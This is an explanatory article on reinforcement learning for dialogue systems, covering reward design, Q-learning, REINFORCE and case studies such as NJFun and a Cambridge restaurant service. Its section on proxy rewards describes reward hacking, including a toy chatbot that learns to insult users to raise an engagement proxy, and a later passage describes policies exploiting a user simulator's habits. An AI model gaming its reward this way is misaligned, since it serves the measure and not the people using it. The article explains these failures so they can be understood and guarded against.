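# Reinforcement learning for dialogue, action choice and story generation: early systems and their rewards

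## How a reward trains a system that uses language

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system makes a choice, receives a number called the reward that measures how well the choice turned out, and adjusts so that choices with high rewards become more likely. For more than two decades, researchers have used RL to train systems that hold conversations, choose actions described in words, or write stories. Some of this work came before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on people's judgments of outputs supplies the reward, and some took place alongside it. In each case, researchers had to decide what the reward would measure, and that decision largely determined what the system learned.

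### The parts of the problem

When a user types "How old are you?" to a chatbot, the *state* is the information the system acts on, here the conversation so far. The *action* is the reply. The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that gives each possible reply a probability in that state. An *episode* is one complete conversation.

Designers choose how much of the past goes into the state. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, kept only the last two turns. If the user gave her name ten turns ago, a policy with that state cannot use it.

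Rewards can arrive after every reply or only at the end. Suppose the user chats for three turns and then clicks a button to say that she liked the conversation, so that the three replies earn 0, 0 and 1. The *return* of a reply is its own reward plus the rewards that follow it in the episode, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the first reply has a return of 0.81, though its own reward was zero. A reward that is zero at almost every step, like this one, is called a *sparse reward*. It makes learning slow because the click does not show which of the three replies pleased the user. Some designers add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, which is called *reward shaping*.

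The *value* of a state is the average return from following the policy from that state onward. In *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing*, Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2022) warn against confusing value with reward, which comes from the environment. The system has to estimate values from experience.

The same formal parts can serve opposite aims. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (Patlan, Tripathi and Korde, 2021) describes a form-filling system that loses reward for each question it asks, and a conversational one that gains reward for longer exchanges of non-trivial remarks. A follow-up question that lowers the first system's reward may well raise the second's.

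### Why imitation was thought insufficient

A system can also learn without a reward, by copying recorded human text. Training a *supervised model* raises the probability of each word that the person wrote, given the words before it. This was the standard way to build a neural chatbot in the mid-2010s. These chatbots wrote fluent sentences, but they often replied "I don't know".

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained such a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top-ranked reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per word, or a probability of about 0.45. "Twenty-five" ranked much lower at −1.64, or about 0.19. "I don't know" occurred in only 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a lot for a single phrase but hardly enough to make it the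 usual answer to a question about age. Probability is also divided among all the ages a film character might give, while "I don't know" is a plausible answer to almost any question, as *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out.

Bland replies alone do not justify using RL, because a simpler method can reduce them. Li and colleagues kept the supervised model but changed how it picked a reply, penalizing replies that were likely whatever the user typed. The number of distinct word pairs per generated word rose from 0.0136 to 0.066. But when Li and colleagues let two copies of a model with this kind of correction talk to each other in 2016, the conversation still became repetitive. One copy asked where the other was going, the other said it was going to the restroom, and from then on both repeated "See you later". They attributed the problem to short-sightedness. Imitation training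 scores a reply only by how likely it is given what came before, so "I don't know" can score well even if it leaves the user with nothing to say.

Text generation also has a problem known as exposure bias. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) explains that during training the model predicts each word from words that a human wrote, but in use it predicts each word from its own earlier output. An early mistake gives it a context that it never saw in training, which leads to more mistakes. RL avoids this because it trains on the system's own output. It can also score a whole reply or conversation at once, but someone has to supply the score.

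### A short menu or a whole vocabulary

An action can be a choice from a short list, such as a few prewritten prompts or the commands that a game accepts at a given moment. If the system instead writes its text word by word, each word is an action and the state includes the words already written.

A system with a menu of ten prompts can try each one many times, but a system that writes has far more options. Ranzato and colleagues give figures of around 10,000 words for its vocabulary and 10 to 30 words for its sentences. That makes 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible sequences of just ten words, nearly all of them gibberish. One can also treat the complete reply as a single action, as Li and colleagues did in 2016, but the set of actions is then infinite. A large vocabulary also slows training. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction* (2018) reports that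 RL ran several times slower than supervised training. Its remedy was to choose a small set of likely words for each input before training began.

### Q-learning

Q-learning, which dates from 1989, suits the menu. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

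Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in that state. The update adds the discounted value of the best next action to the reward, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that total. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose a chatbot chooses from a menu of prewritten replies and estimates the return of "Why do you ask?" at 0.5. It sends that reply, earns no reward, and reaches a state where the best reply has an estimate of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.522. A good ending thus raises the estimates of the replies that led to it, one step further back each time the system goes through the same states.

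The system usually picks the reply with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random because it can't learn about replies it never tries. When the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning provably converges to the correct ones if the system keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The system can realistically keep trying every action when it chooses from a menu of replies, but not when it chooses among 10⁴⁰ sentences, which are also too many to search for the highest estimate.

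Li and colleagues had another reason for avoiding Q-learning in their 2016 work. They wanted to start from a supervised model, which already produces plausible replies. But that model outputs word probabilities, whereas Q-learning needs estimates of future reward. The two can differ by orders of magnitude, so the supervised model is not a useful starting point for Q-learning.

### Policy gradient and REINFORCE

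A *policy gradient* method skips the table of estimates and adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. The basic version is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The system samples an action, observes the reward r, and changes each parameter w of the policy by

Δw = α (r − b) × ∂ ln π(a | s) / ∂w

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The last factor is the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The number b is a *baseline*, a reward to compare with. If r beats the baseline, the action becomes more likely, and if r falls short, less likely.

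Here is the smallest useful example. The chatbot has two possible replies to the question about its age. "I don't know" has probability 0.8 and reward 0.1. The specific reply "Twenty-five" has probability 0.2 and reward 0.9. The expected reward is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

The network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each reply, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to a logit works out at the reply's probability times the gap between its reward and the expected reward:

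- "I don't know": 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.26) = −0.128
- "Twenty-five": 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.26) = +0.128

One step of size 1 along this gradient lowers the probability of "I don't know" from 0.80 to about 0.756 and raises the expected reward from 0.26 to about 0.295. With repeated steps, the specific reply becomes more likely than "I don't know".

In real training nobody knows the reward of every possible reply, so the system has to learn from samples, and a baseline can reduce how much the updates vary from sample to sample. With no baseline (b = 0), sampling "I don't know" changes its logit by 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.02. This makes the bad reply more likely, because its reward was above zero, and it happens four times out of five. The fifth time, the system samples "Twenty-five", and the logit of "I don't know" drops by 0.72. The average change is −0.128. With b = 0.26, the two possible changes become −0.032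 and −0.512. The average is still −0.128, but the spread is smaller and both samples make the bad reply less likely.

Williams proved the general result behind this arithmetic. With a single learning rate α, the average update is α times the gradient of the expected reward for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled action. His proof gave no reason to prefer one such baseline over another, and he noted only a general belief that comparing rewards with an estimate of the usual reward works better. He also extended the method to episodes with a single reward at the end, which is the form needed for text.

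For a reply written word by word, the system adds up the gradient contributions of all the words and multiplies the sum by the same (r − b). A good word in a poor reply is therefore penalized along with the rest, and the system needs many samples to distinguish good words from bad ones. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this is close to ordinary supervised training. The gradient for each word has the same form, but the model's chosen word replaces the human's and (r − b) weights the gradient, so the system in effect learns to imitate its own output selectively.

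Self-imitation works poorly from a random start because the policy produces nothing worth imitating. Ranzato and colleagues could never get plain REINFORCE to converge this way in a reasonable time. Perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, is about 10,000 for an untrained model and 50 for a good supervised one. Over ten words, that is the difference between 10⁴⁰ options and about 10¹⁷. They therefore trained the model by imitation first, then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence, and extended it a few words at a time until it covered the whole sentence. Li and colleagues adopted a similar schedule the following year.

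### Where the number comes from

In most language tasks the states and actions more or less suggest themselves. The reward doesn't. Uc-Cetina and colleagues make this point about parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar, where the grammar supplies every part of the problem except the reward, which the designer has to invent. Designers of dialogue and story systems have drawn on a handful of sources:

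| Source of reward | What the number records | A typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Whether the user got what he or she came for | One late number for a whole conversation |
| Game score | Points that the game awards | Points can be rare |
| Written formula | Quantities computed from the text, such as repetition | Omits whatever the designer did not think of |
| Overlap with reference text | Words shared with a human-written version | A good text in other words scores badly |
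| User behaviour | Signs such as how long people keep chatting | People stay for reasons other than quality |
| Human judgment | Ratings, or choices between two texts | Slow to collect, and judges disagree |

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A *proxy reward* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. A game score, for example, is a proxy if the designer wants a program that understands the game's text, but not if the designer only wants a high score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) traces proxies to handwritten formulas and to rewards that a model infers from human feedback, both of which can be wrong.

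*Reward hacking* is raising the reward in a way that does not serve the purpose for which somebody chose it. To see how it comes about, give the chatbot a third possible reply, an insult, which it almost never uses at first. The designer wants helpful answers but measures whether the user keeps typing:

| Reply | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | about 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
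| "Twenty-five" | about 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| An insult | almost 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The proxy looks fine on the replies that the starting policy gives, because it ranks the specific answer above the evasion. But training on it produces a chatbot that insults everybody, with a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0, down from 0.26 before training.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definitions on this pattern. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under some base policy, and says reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* requires only that the proxy greatly overestimate the true reward of some action in some state. By that definition, the insult counts even before training. Almost any proxy overrates something, so comparison with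 a base policy is the more useful test of a trained system, though it requires some independent measure of true reward. The natural base policy for a chatbot is the supervised model, and one common safeguard is a penalty for moving far from it (a *KL penalty*).

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return, and finds that this almost never holds. Expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes each action in each state times the reward there. Shifting probability from one reply to another changes both the proxy return and the true return, and unless the two rewards agree about every possible shift, some shift raises one and lowers the other. Over the set of all policies that choose with some randomness, a proxy is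 unhackable only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so provides nothing to learn from.

Real training runs show the effect even with two measures that sound nearly interchangeable. Ranzato and colleagues trained models to write headlines for news articles, among other tasks, with rewards based on overlap with the published headline. BLEU measures mainly how much of the output appears in the reference, and ROUGE-2 how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output. Training on BLEU raised BLEU from the supervised model's 8.16 to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 15.1. Training on ROUGE-2 raised that score further, to 16.22, but lowered BLEU to 5.80. If BLEU were the true aim, the second run would be reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, and no one could have detected it from the ROUGE-2 score alone.

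## A telephone guide rewarded for completed tasks: NJFun

Some early systems that learned to converse by RL were telephone services that looked up information for callers. Such a service picks each remark from a short menu of prepared prompts, but its designers still have to decide what makes a call good. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) chose a strict measure in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*. Their service, NJFun, suggested things to do in New Jersey and received a positive reward only if it searched for exactly what the caller wanted. They built on two ideas that researchers at AT&T had developed in the late 1990s.

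### Dialogue as a decision process

Designers of telephone services normally wrote the rules of conversation by hand, tried a few versions on callers and compared the results. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (1998), in *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies*, proposed treating the design as an optimization problem. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the conversation got there. Once a dialogue is described this way, standard algorithms can find the policy with the highest expected reward.

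Levin and colleagues tried the idea on a travel-planning service with a simulated caller. The service learned to collect many of the traveller's requirements before searching for flights. Their fuller account, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), describes the objective as a function of whichever dimensions of the dialogue matter for the application, so the designer still has to write it and decide how much each dimension should count.

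### A reward fitted to satisfaction

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) illustrates the difficulty with two train timetable services. One repeated details back to the caller and asked for a yes or no, while the other confirmed them as part of its next question. The first service completed more requests, but its calls were about twice as long, and the comparison didn't show whether completion or call length mattered more.

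Their method, PARADISE, lets callers settle the question. People carry out assigned tasks and then rate the service. Linear regression finds the weights on task success and on various costs, such as the number of turns, that best predict the ratings. For success the method uses a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that the service and the caller got right, and P(E) is the share they would get right by chance. In an invented example, they get 79.5% right and would get 7.9% right by chance, so κ is 0.777. Because κ corrects for chance, designers can compare services whose tasks differ in difficulty.

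Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, turned such a formula into a reward for ELVIS, a service that read people their email over the phone. ELVIS could ask directive or open questions, and it had several ways of summarizing and reading out messages. In training, 73 people made 219 calls to a version that chose among these at random. The regression gave

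reward = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

after Walker had put the four measures on a common scale. Completion is the caller's own report of having finished the task, and recognition is how accurately ELVIS understood speech. Rejections are the share of turns in which ELVIS said that it had not understood.

The positive weight on rejections is odd because it rewards a service for failing to understand. The weight reflects only a correlation with high ratings in the recorded calls, so more rejections wouldn't necessarily please callers. ELVIS had little opportunity to exploit this weight because it didn't directly control when to reject an utterance. The formula also explained only 39% of the variation in ratings.

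Six new callers then tried the learned policy in 18 calls. Their average satisfaction was 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 in training. If the policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in twenty (p = 0.047). The average call got longer, from 312 to 369 seconds, and recognition, the measure with the largest weight, hardly changed. The result is suggestive at best because there were only six callers.

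Walker argued that task completion would have been useless as a reward for ELVIS because callers could finish their tasks with any of its strategies. She also helped design NJFun, which did use task completion as its reward. This could work because NJFun's designers defined completion so strictly that only about half of the training calls qualified.

### The choices open to NJFun

NJFun held a database of museums, wineries, zoos and six other kinds of attraction. The service needed an activity, a location and a time of day to search it. Its speech recognizer made frequent mistakes, which raised two questions that dialogue designers disagreed about.

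One question was who should take the initiative. If NJFun asks "How may I help you?", the caller can give all three details at once, but the recognizer must handle almost any sentence. If it asks for the name of a town, the caller has less freedom, but the recognizer only has to recognize town names. NJFun could also ask a directive question while still accepting extra details. The other question was whether to confirm what it had heard. Confirmation catches errors, but it makes the call longer and may annoy callers whom the service understood correctly.

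Singh and colleagues described each point in a call with seven numbers:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Greeting | 0 = not yet given, 1 = given |
| Current detail | 1 = activity, 2 = location, 3 = time, 4 = finished |
| Confidence | 0, 1, 2 = low, medium, high; 3 = caller confirmed; 4 = caller said no |
| Value | 0 = not obtained, 1 = obtained |
| Tries | 0 to 2, a count of tries for the current detail |
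| Grammar | 0 = recognizer listened broadly, 1 = narrowly |
| History | 1 = earlier details went smoothly, 0 = otherwise |

NJFun stored the name of the town separately from these for the database search, because the choice between confirming and moving on did not depend on which town the caller had named.

Only 62 combinations of these values could occur in a call. In 42 of them, NJFun could choose between two actions, which gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. The designers fixed everything else by hand. In the simulations by Levin and colleagues, the system could say goodbye as its first move and had to learn not to. NJFun took calls from real people, so Singh and colleagues allowed only choices that would make sense to a caller. This also limited the harm a badly chosen reward could do, because every available policy asked for each detail at most twice and then searched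 the database.

### A winery call, state by state

One caller wanted to taste wine in Lambertville in the morning. He or she said so in reply to the opening question, and the recognizer garbled the sentence but picked out all three details. The call then went through five states, with the numbers in the order of the table above:

| State | Situation | NJFun's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | The call begins | Asks "How may I help you?" | 0 |
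| 1 1 2 1 0 0 0 | It has an activity, with high confidence | Moves on without confirming | 0 |
| 1 2 2 1 0 0 1 | It has a location, with high confidence | Asks whether the caller said Lambertville | 0 |
| 1 3 2 1 0 0 1 | It has a time, with high confidence | Asks whether the caller said morning | 0 |
| 1 4 0 0 0 0 0 | It has finished collecting details | Searches and reads out a winery | +1 |

The caller answered yes to both questions and, when NJFun asked for feedback at the end, said "good". That feedback did not affect the reward, which was +1 because the database query matched the activity, location and time in the task the experimenters had assigned. Any other query would have earned −1.

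A nearly completed task therefore earned the same reward as a complete failure. Another caller had to find historic sites to visit in Stanhope in the morning. The recognizer first returned "zoo", an error that NJFun corrected. But NJFun never obtained the location, and when it prompted for the time, the caller said "Stanhope". It searched the whole state and found 11 historic sites that were open in the morning. It had two details right and none wrong, but the reward was −1.

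### From random calls to a policy

Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, note that training on human callers is possible in theory but hard in practice, because there are so many possible dialogues. Singh and colleagues were able to train NJFun on human callers by keeping the state small. They recruited 54 AT&T employees from outside the project and gave each six tasks, which produced 311 complete calls. NJFun chose at random wherever it had a choice, and it opened with the directive greeting in 155 calls and the open one in 156.

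They then used counts to estimate how callers respond. The estimated probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is the number of times this happened, divided by the number of times NJFun took action a in state s. Some estimates rested on little data, because calls passed through eight of the states fewer than ten times each.

With these probabilities they could calculate the value of every action. Unlike Q-learning, the method they used, *value iteration*, works on the whole model at once and recalculates all the estimates again and again until they stop changing:

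Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the average immediate reward, which here is zero until the call ends, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

As a made-up example, suppose NJFun skipped confirmation 40 times in a certain state. In 30 of those calls it reached a state worth 0.5, and in the other 10 a state worth −0.6. Skipping is then worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = 0.225. If confirming is worth 0.3, the policy should confirm.

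The method evaluates each choice separately and combines the results, so 311 calls could be enough to search 4.4 trillion policies without any call having to follow the best policy from beginning to end. But combining the results is only valid if the seven numbers capture everything relevant about the call so far.

Singh and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1 after finding that reasonable alternatives did not change the policy. An extra question therefore did not itself reduce the total reward, as long as the final query was correct.

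The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?" and asked more directive questions if it had to ask again. It confirmed mainly when the recognizer's confidence was low, though the threshold varied by detail. ELVIS had learned to prefer directive questions from the start, possibly because it had to keep the same style for the whole call, while NJFun could switch to a more directive question if an open one failed.

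### More completed tasks

A new group of 21 people tested the learned policy on the same six tasks, in 124 calls. The completion rate rose from 52% in training to 64%, and the average reward from 0.048 to 0.274. The p-value was 0.059. Singh and colleagues note that researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05 for significance and call values between 0.05 and 0.10 a trend, but they describe the improvement as significant in their discussion.

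Two related measures also improved. The first, which gives partial credit for correct details as long as none is wrong, rose from 1.72 to 2.18 out of 3 (p = 0.029). The second, which approximates the accuracy of speech recognition in the final query, rose from 2.48 to 2.67 out of 3 (p = 0.038). Neither was used as the reward, but both measure much the same thing, so they are hardly independent confirmation. Together with the result for the reward itself, they make it likely that the learned policy beat random choice.

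Random choice is a weak baseline, however, and an expert could presumably have written a better policy. Singh and colleagues used the training calls to compare the learned policy with five standard policies from the literature, rather than running a rival system. This was possible because a few training calls happened to follow any given policy throughout. The 12 calls that matched the learned policy had an average reward of 0.67. All five standard policies did worse. The best of them, which used open questions and always confirmed, averaged 0.27 over 11 calls, but the difference between it and the learned policy was not significant.

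This comparison favors the learned policy, which was selected partly for its success in the same calls. The model predicted that it would earn an average reward of 0.534, equivalent to completing 77% of tasks, but it earned 0.274 with new callers, almost exactly what the best standard policy had earned in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether NJFun learned a better policy than a sensible designer would have chosen, though it did find a reasonable one without anyone having to choose it.

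Singh and colleagues also tested their model of callers. They generated 1,000 random policies and compared the model's predicted reward for each with the average reward in the training calls that matched that policy. The correlation was 0.31 overall and 0.5 for policies with more than ten matching calls, so the predictions were better than guesswork. But they had built the model from these same calls, so the test could not show how well the model would predict the behaviour of new callers.

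### No happier callers

After each call, people answered a survey on the web. If completing more tasks made the service more pleasant to use, the answers should have improved. They did not:

| Survey measure | Range | Training | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall feedback | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find the place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
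| NJFun understood me | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

None of these changes is significant, and three of the five are for the worse. With 21 test callers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, so the figures do not prove that satisfaction stayed the same. On all five measures, though, the answers moved towards the middle, with fewer callers giving very good or very bad reports of the new policy. Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

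Some gap between the reward and the ratings is unsurprising, because the reward didn't measure how easy or tedious a call was. Callers may also judge success by different standards. Walker mentions earlier results in which callers' belief that they had finished the task predicted their satisfaction better than an objective check did. A person who wanted historic sites in Stanhope might be content with a list covering all of New Jersey, while another might resent having to confirm every detail of a perfect query.

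The average also combined different results for early and late calls. Singh and colleagues treated people as novices in their first two tasks and as experts in the remaining four. Completion rose from 46% to 69% among experts (p < 0.001) but fell from 66% to 55% among novices, a change that was not significant. One explanation is that the reward counted every call equally and about two thirds of the training calls came from experts. The seven numbers did not include a caller's experience, so NJFun could not learn separate policies for novices and experts and instead learned a compromise weighted toward experts.

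However, the "experts" were the same people a few calls later, and because everyone did the tasks in the same order, they were also doing different tasks. The new policy may have suited evening shows and afternoons in the park better than museums and cruises, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of experience. A reward fitted to ratings might not have solved this problem either, since the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE could predict ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users.

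### A goal known in advance

Singh and colleagues calculated the reward by comparing the search in NJFun's log with what the caller wanted, which they knew from the task descriptions they had written. Each task had its own web page, so they could match each call to its description and label all 311 calls automatically.

An ordinary telephone service has no such description of what the caller wants. Suppose a caller asks for Lambertville, the recognizer returns "Morristown" with high confidence, and NJFun moves on without confirming. The log then shows a complete query with three values recognized with high confidence, as it would if the caller had wanted Morristown. A real caller may also have no fixed goal, or may be happy with a winery in the next town, in which case a search that differs from the original request is not a failure.

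PARADISE has the same difficulty, because its kappa statistic needs the same kind of answer key. For ELVIS, Walker used the caller's own report of completion instead of a key, but someone still had to score recognition accuracy by hand from recordings. She noted that ELVIS could not learn during live use until someone found a way to calculate or approximate the reward automatically.

NJFun asked every caller for a rating of "good", "so-so" or "bad", which can be collected without knowing the caller's task. But the overall feedback in the survey, on the same three-point scale, fell from 0.18 to 0.11 while task completion rose, so a policy trained on such ratings might have been quite different. A service that uses task completion as its reward but doesn't know what its callers want has to estimate from each call whether it succeeded.

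## A restaurant adviser that estimates its own success

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) trained a telephone service that recommended restaurants in Cambridge, England, from a database of about 150 venues. Callers could narrow the search by type of food, area and price, then ask for a phone number, address or postcode. The service didn't know in advance what callers wanted. After each call, it estimated whether the caller would rate the call a success and used that estimate in its reward.

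### Two ways to judge a call

Researchers who pay people to make test calls can judge success by comparing the call with the assigned task, as NJFun's designers did, or by asking the caller. The two methods often give different results. Su and colleagues give the example of a caller told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The service suggests one and gives the phone number, and the caller says goodbye without asking for the address. The call fails when compared with the task but succeeds in the caller's judgment, because the service answered everything the caller asked.

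The caller's view seems fairer to the service here, but paid callers forget parts of the task or answer carelessly, and real customers often won't stay on the line to give feedback. Earlier work at Cambridge trained only on calls where both methods agreed, which throws away data and still requires somebody to know the caller's task.

### Twenty points for success, one point off per turn

The reward combined success with a charge for the caller's time:

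reward = 20 × success − number of turns

The reward for a call is 20 times its success, which is 1 or 0, minus the number of turns. A call that fails after 4 turns gets a reward of −4, and one that succeeds after 14 turns gets 20 − 14 = 6. A call that succeeds after 25 turns gets −5, slightly less than the call that failed after 4.

Unlike in NJFun, each extra question lowers the reward by one point, so it is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Giving up can also earn a higher reward than continuing. If six more turns would bring only a 20% chance of success, the expected reward for continuing is 0.2 × 20 − 6 = −2, and a policy that could end the call would do better to hang up. Both results depend on the 20-point reward for success, which the designers chose.

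### Uncertainty about what the caller said

NJFun acted on the speech recognizer's best guess and a rough confidence level. A *partially observable Markov decision process* treats what the caller wants as a hidden part of the state, and the system keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possibility. Suppose a caller is equally likely to want the north or the south of town. The recognizer returns "south" 70% of the time when the caller says "south" and 20% of the time when the caller says "north". After the recognizer returns "south" once, the system's belief in south is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. If the system asks again and gets "south" again, and the errors are independent, the belief rises to about 0.92. The policy uses these probabilities to choose the next remark, so the system can learn how high a probability should be before it recommends a restaurant. The service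 in Cambridge tracked beliefs in this way and used them to help choose what to say, but it still had no way to check at the end whether it had been right.

### From a call to a probability of success

Su and colleagues first turned each call, whatever its length, into a list of 64 numbers. They described every turn with 74 features, including the most likely meaning of the caller's words, the current beliefs, the service's reply and how many turns had passed. One neural network compressed the whole sequence into the 64 numbers, and a second network reconstructed the original features from them. Training both to reduce the reconstruction error forces the 64 numbers to keep the main facts about a call. The training needed no ratings, but it relied on 8,565 recorded calls about Cambridge restaurants, so a designer starting in a new field would have to collect calls first.

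The next step was a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of a new case from similar earlier cases and also gives the uncertainty of its prediction. Two calls count as similar if their lists of numbers are close together. For a new call the model produces a score with mean μ and variance σ², and converts it to a probability of success:

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If the mean μ is 2 and the variance σ² is 1, the estimated probability of success is about 0.92. The variance is larger when a call is unlike earlier ones, and if it is 8, the same mean gives about 0.75. The model also includes a term for noise in the ratings, so that one odd rating doesn't outweigh those from many similar calls.

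The service asked for a rating only if the estimated probability of success lay between 0.15 and 0.85. Outside this range, it relied on its own prediction. In the example, it would ask about the second call but not the first. The question was "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", and the answer set the reward for that call and became new data for the Gaussian process. The range was wider during the first 50 calls, when the model had little data.

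### Fewer questions for callers

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, made the training calls. Su and colleagues compared four versions of the service that differed only in how they decided whether a call had succeeded. They trained three policies with each version and averaged the results:

| How the service judged success | Ratings requested | Rated a success, calls 400–500 | Rated a success, calls 500–850 |
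|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, if it matched the assigned task | Every call | 85.0% | Not continued |
| Network trained on simulated calls | None | 89.0% | Not continued |
| Rating alone | Every call | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process | About 150 in 850 calls | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The Gaussian process thus avoided more than four fifths of the questions. The last three versions did not differ significantly up to call 500. After that, the Gaussian process did significantly better than ratings alone, presumably because it smoothed out careless answers. The first version needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones.

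The percentages count callers who said they had found everything, the same unreliable judgment that motivated the work. Su and colleagues note that callers often reported success when comparison with the assigned task showed that the call had failed. The experiment is therefore evidence that the service could learn to satisfy callers with few questions, but not that callers got the information they set out to get.

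The reward model also counted too many failed calls as successes. Across the three policies, the service relied on the model's prediction for 2,096 calls, and callers rated 204 of these as failures. The model recognized only 52% of the 204, so about 98 failed calls received the 20-point bonus. Its overall accuracy was 95%, compared with 90% for predicting success every time. Its confident mistakes are hard to correct because the service asks for a rating only when the prediction is uncertain.

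### Practising on simulated callers

The second version in the table learned to recognize success from 1,000 conversations with a *user simulator*, a program that plays the caller. Its designers can run as many conversations as they like, and they can compute success exactly because the simulator starts with a set goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant in the north. Su and colleagues objected that simulators are costly to build and only roughly resemble real callers.

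A policy can exploit that difference. If a simulated caller always gave the food, area and price in reply to an open question, a policy trained on it would learn to ask one open question and then search. It would succeed nearly every time in simulation but fail with people who mention only the food. This could happen even if the reward formula were right, because the policy would have adapted to the simulator's habits. The Cambridge experiment avoided the worst of this problem because it used simulated calls only to train the model that estimated success, and trained the policy on calls with people.

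### Recorded conversations with known goals

Recorded conversations are another way to avoid training on live callers. MultiWOZ, a dataset that researchers released in 2018, covers hotels, restaurants, trains and four other domains. The user's goal comes with each conversation, so a program can check whether the system offered a suitable place (the Inform rate) and whether it answered every request (the Success rate). Researchers usually report a combined score:

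combined score = (Inform + Success) / 2 + BLEU

BLEU, which measures a reply's overlap with a human-written one, is used as a proxy for fluency. A system with an Inform rate of 90, a Success rate of 80 and a BLEU score of 18 gets a combined score of 103.

Many systems used only success or failure as a reward, which is sparse. In *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (2023), Feng, Yang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to score every turn. Only whole conversations had a combined score, so the model learned from those. Suppose three conversations score 100, 60 and 40, which are 50%, 30% and 20% of their total. In one version of the method, training adjusts the turn scores until their sums for the three conversations have roughly the same proportions. Turns that tend to appear in good conversations therefore get higher rewards.

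They used these rewards in two ways. The first gave highly rewarded turns more weight when training the model to imitate the recorded replies. The second was a policy gradient. REINFORCE was too erratic with a vocabulary of more than 30,000 words, so they used a smoother approximation of sampling that lets the gradient pass through the reward model.

An earlier imitation-trained model with the same basic design had a combined score of 97.78. Weighted imitation raised this to 106.27, and adding the policy gradient brought it to 106.83. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from choosing which human replies to imitate rather than from trying new ones. The Success rate rose from 74.91 to 84.32. But the reward model had learned to predict the combined score, so that score would be expected to rise even if users gained nothing. Feng and colleagues also asked ten people to rate replies to 50 randomly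 chosen turns, and the raters preferred the new model to two strong rivals. This is some independent evidence, but ratings of single replies can't show whether a whole conversation would have given users what they needed, such as a hotel room.

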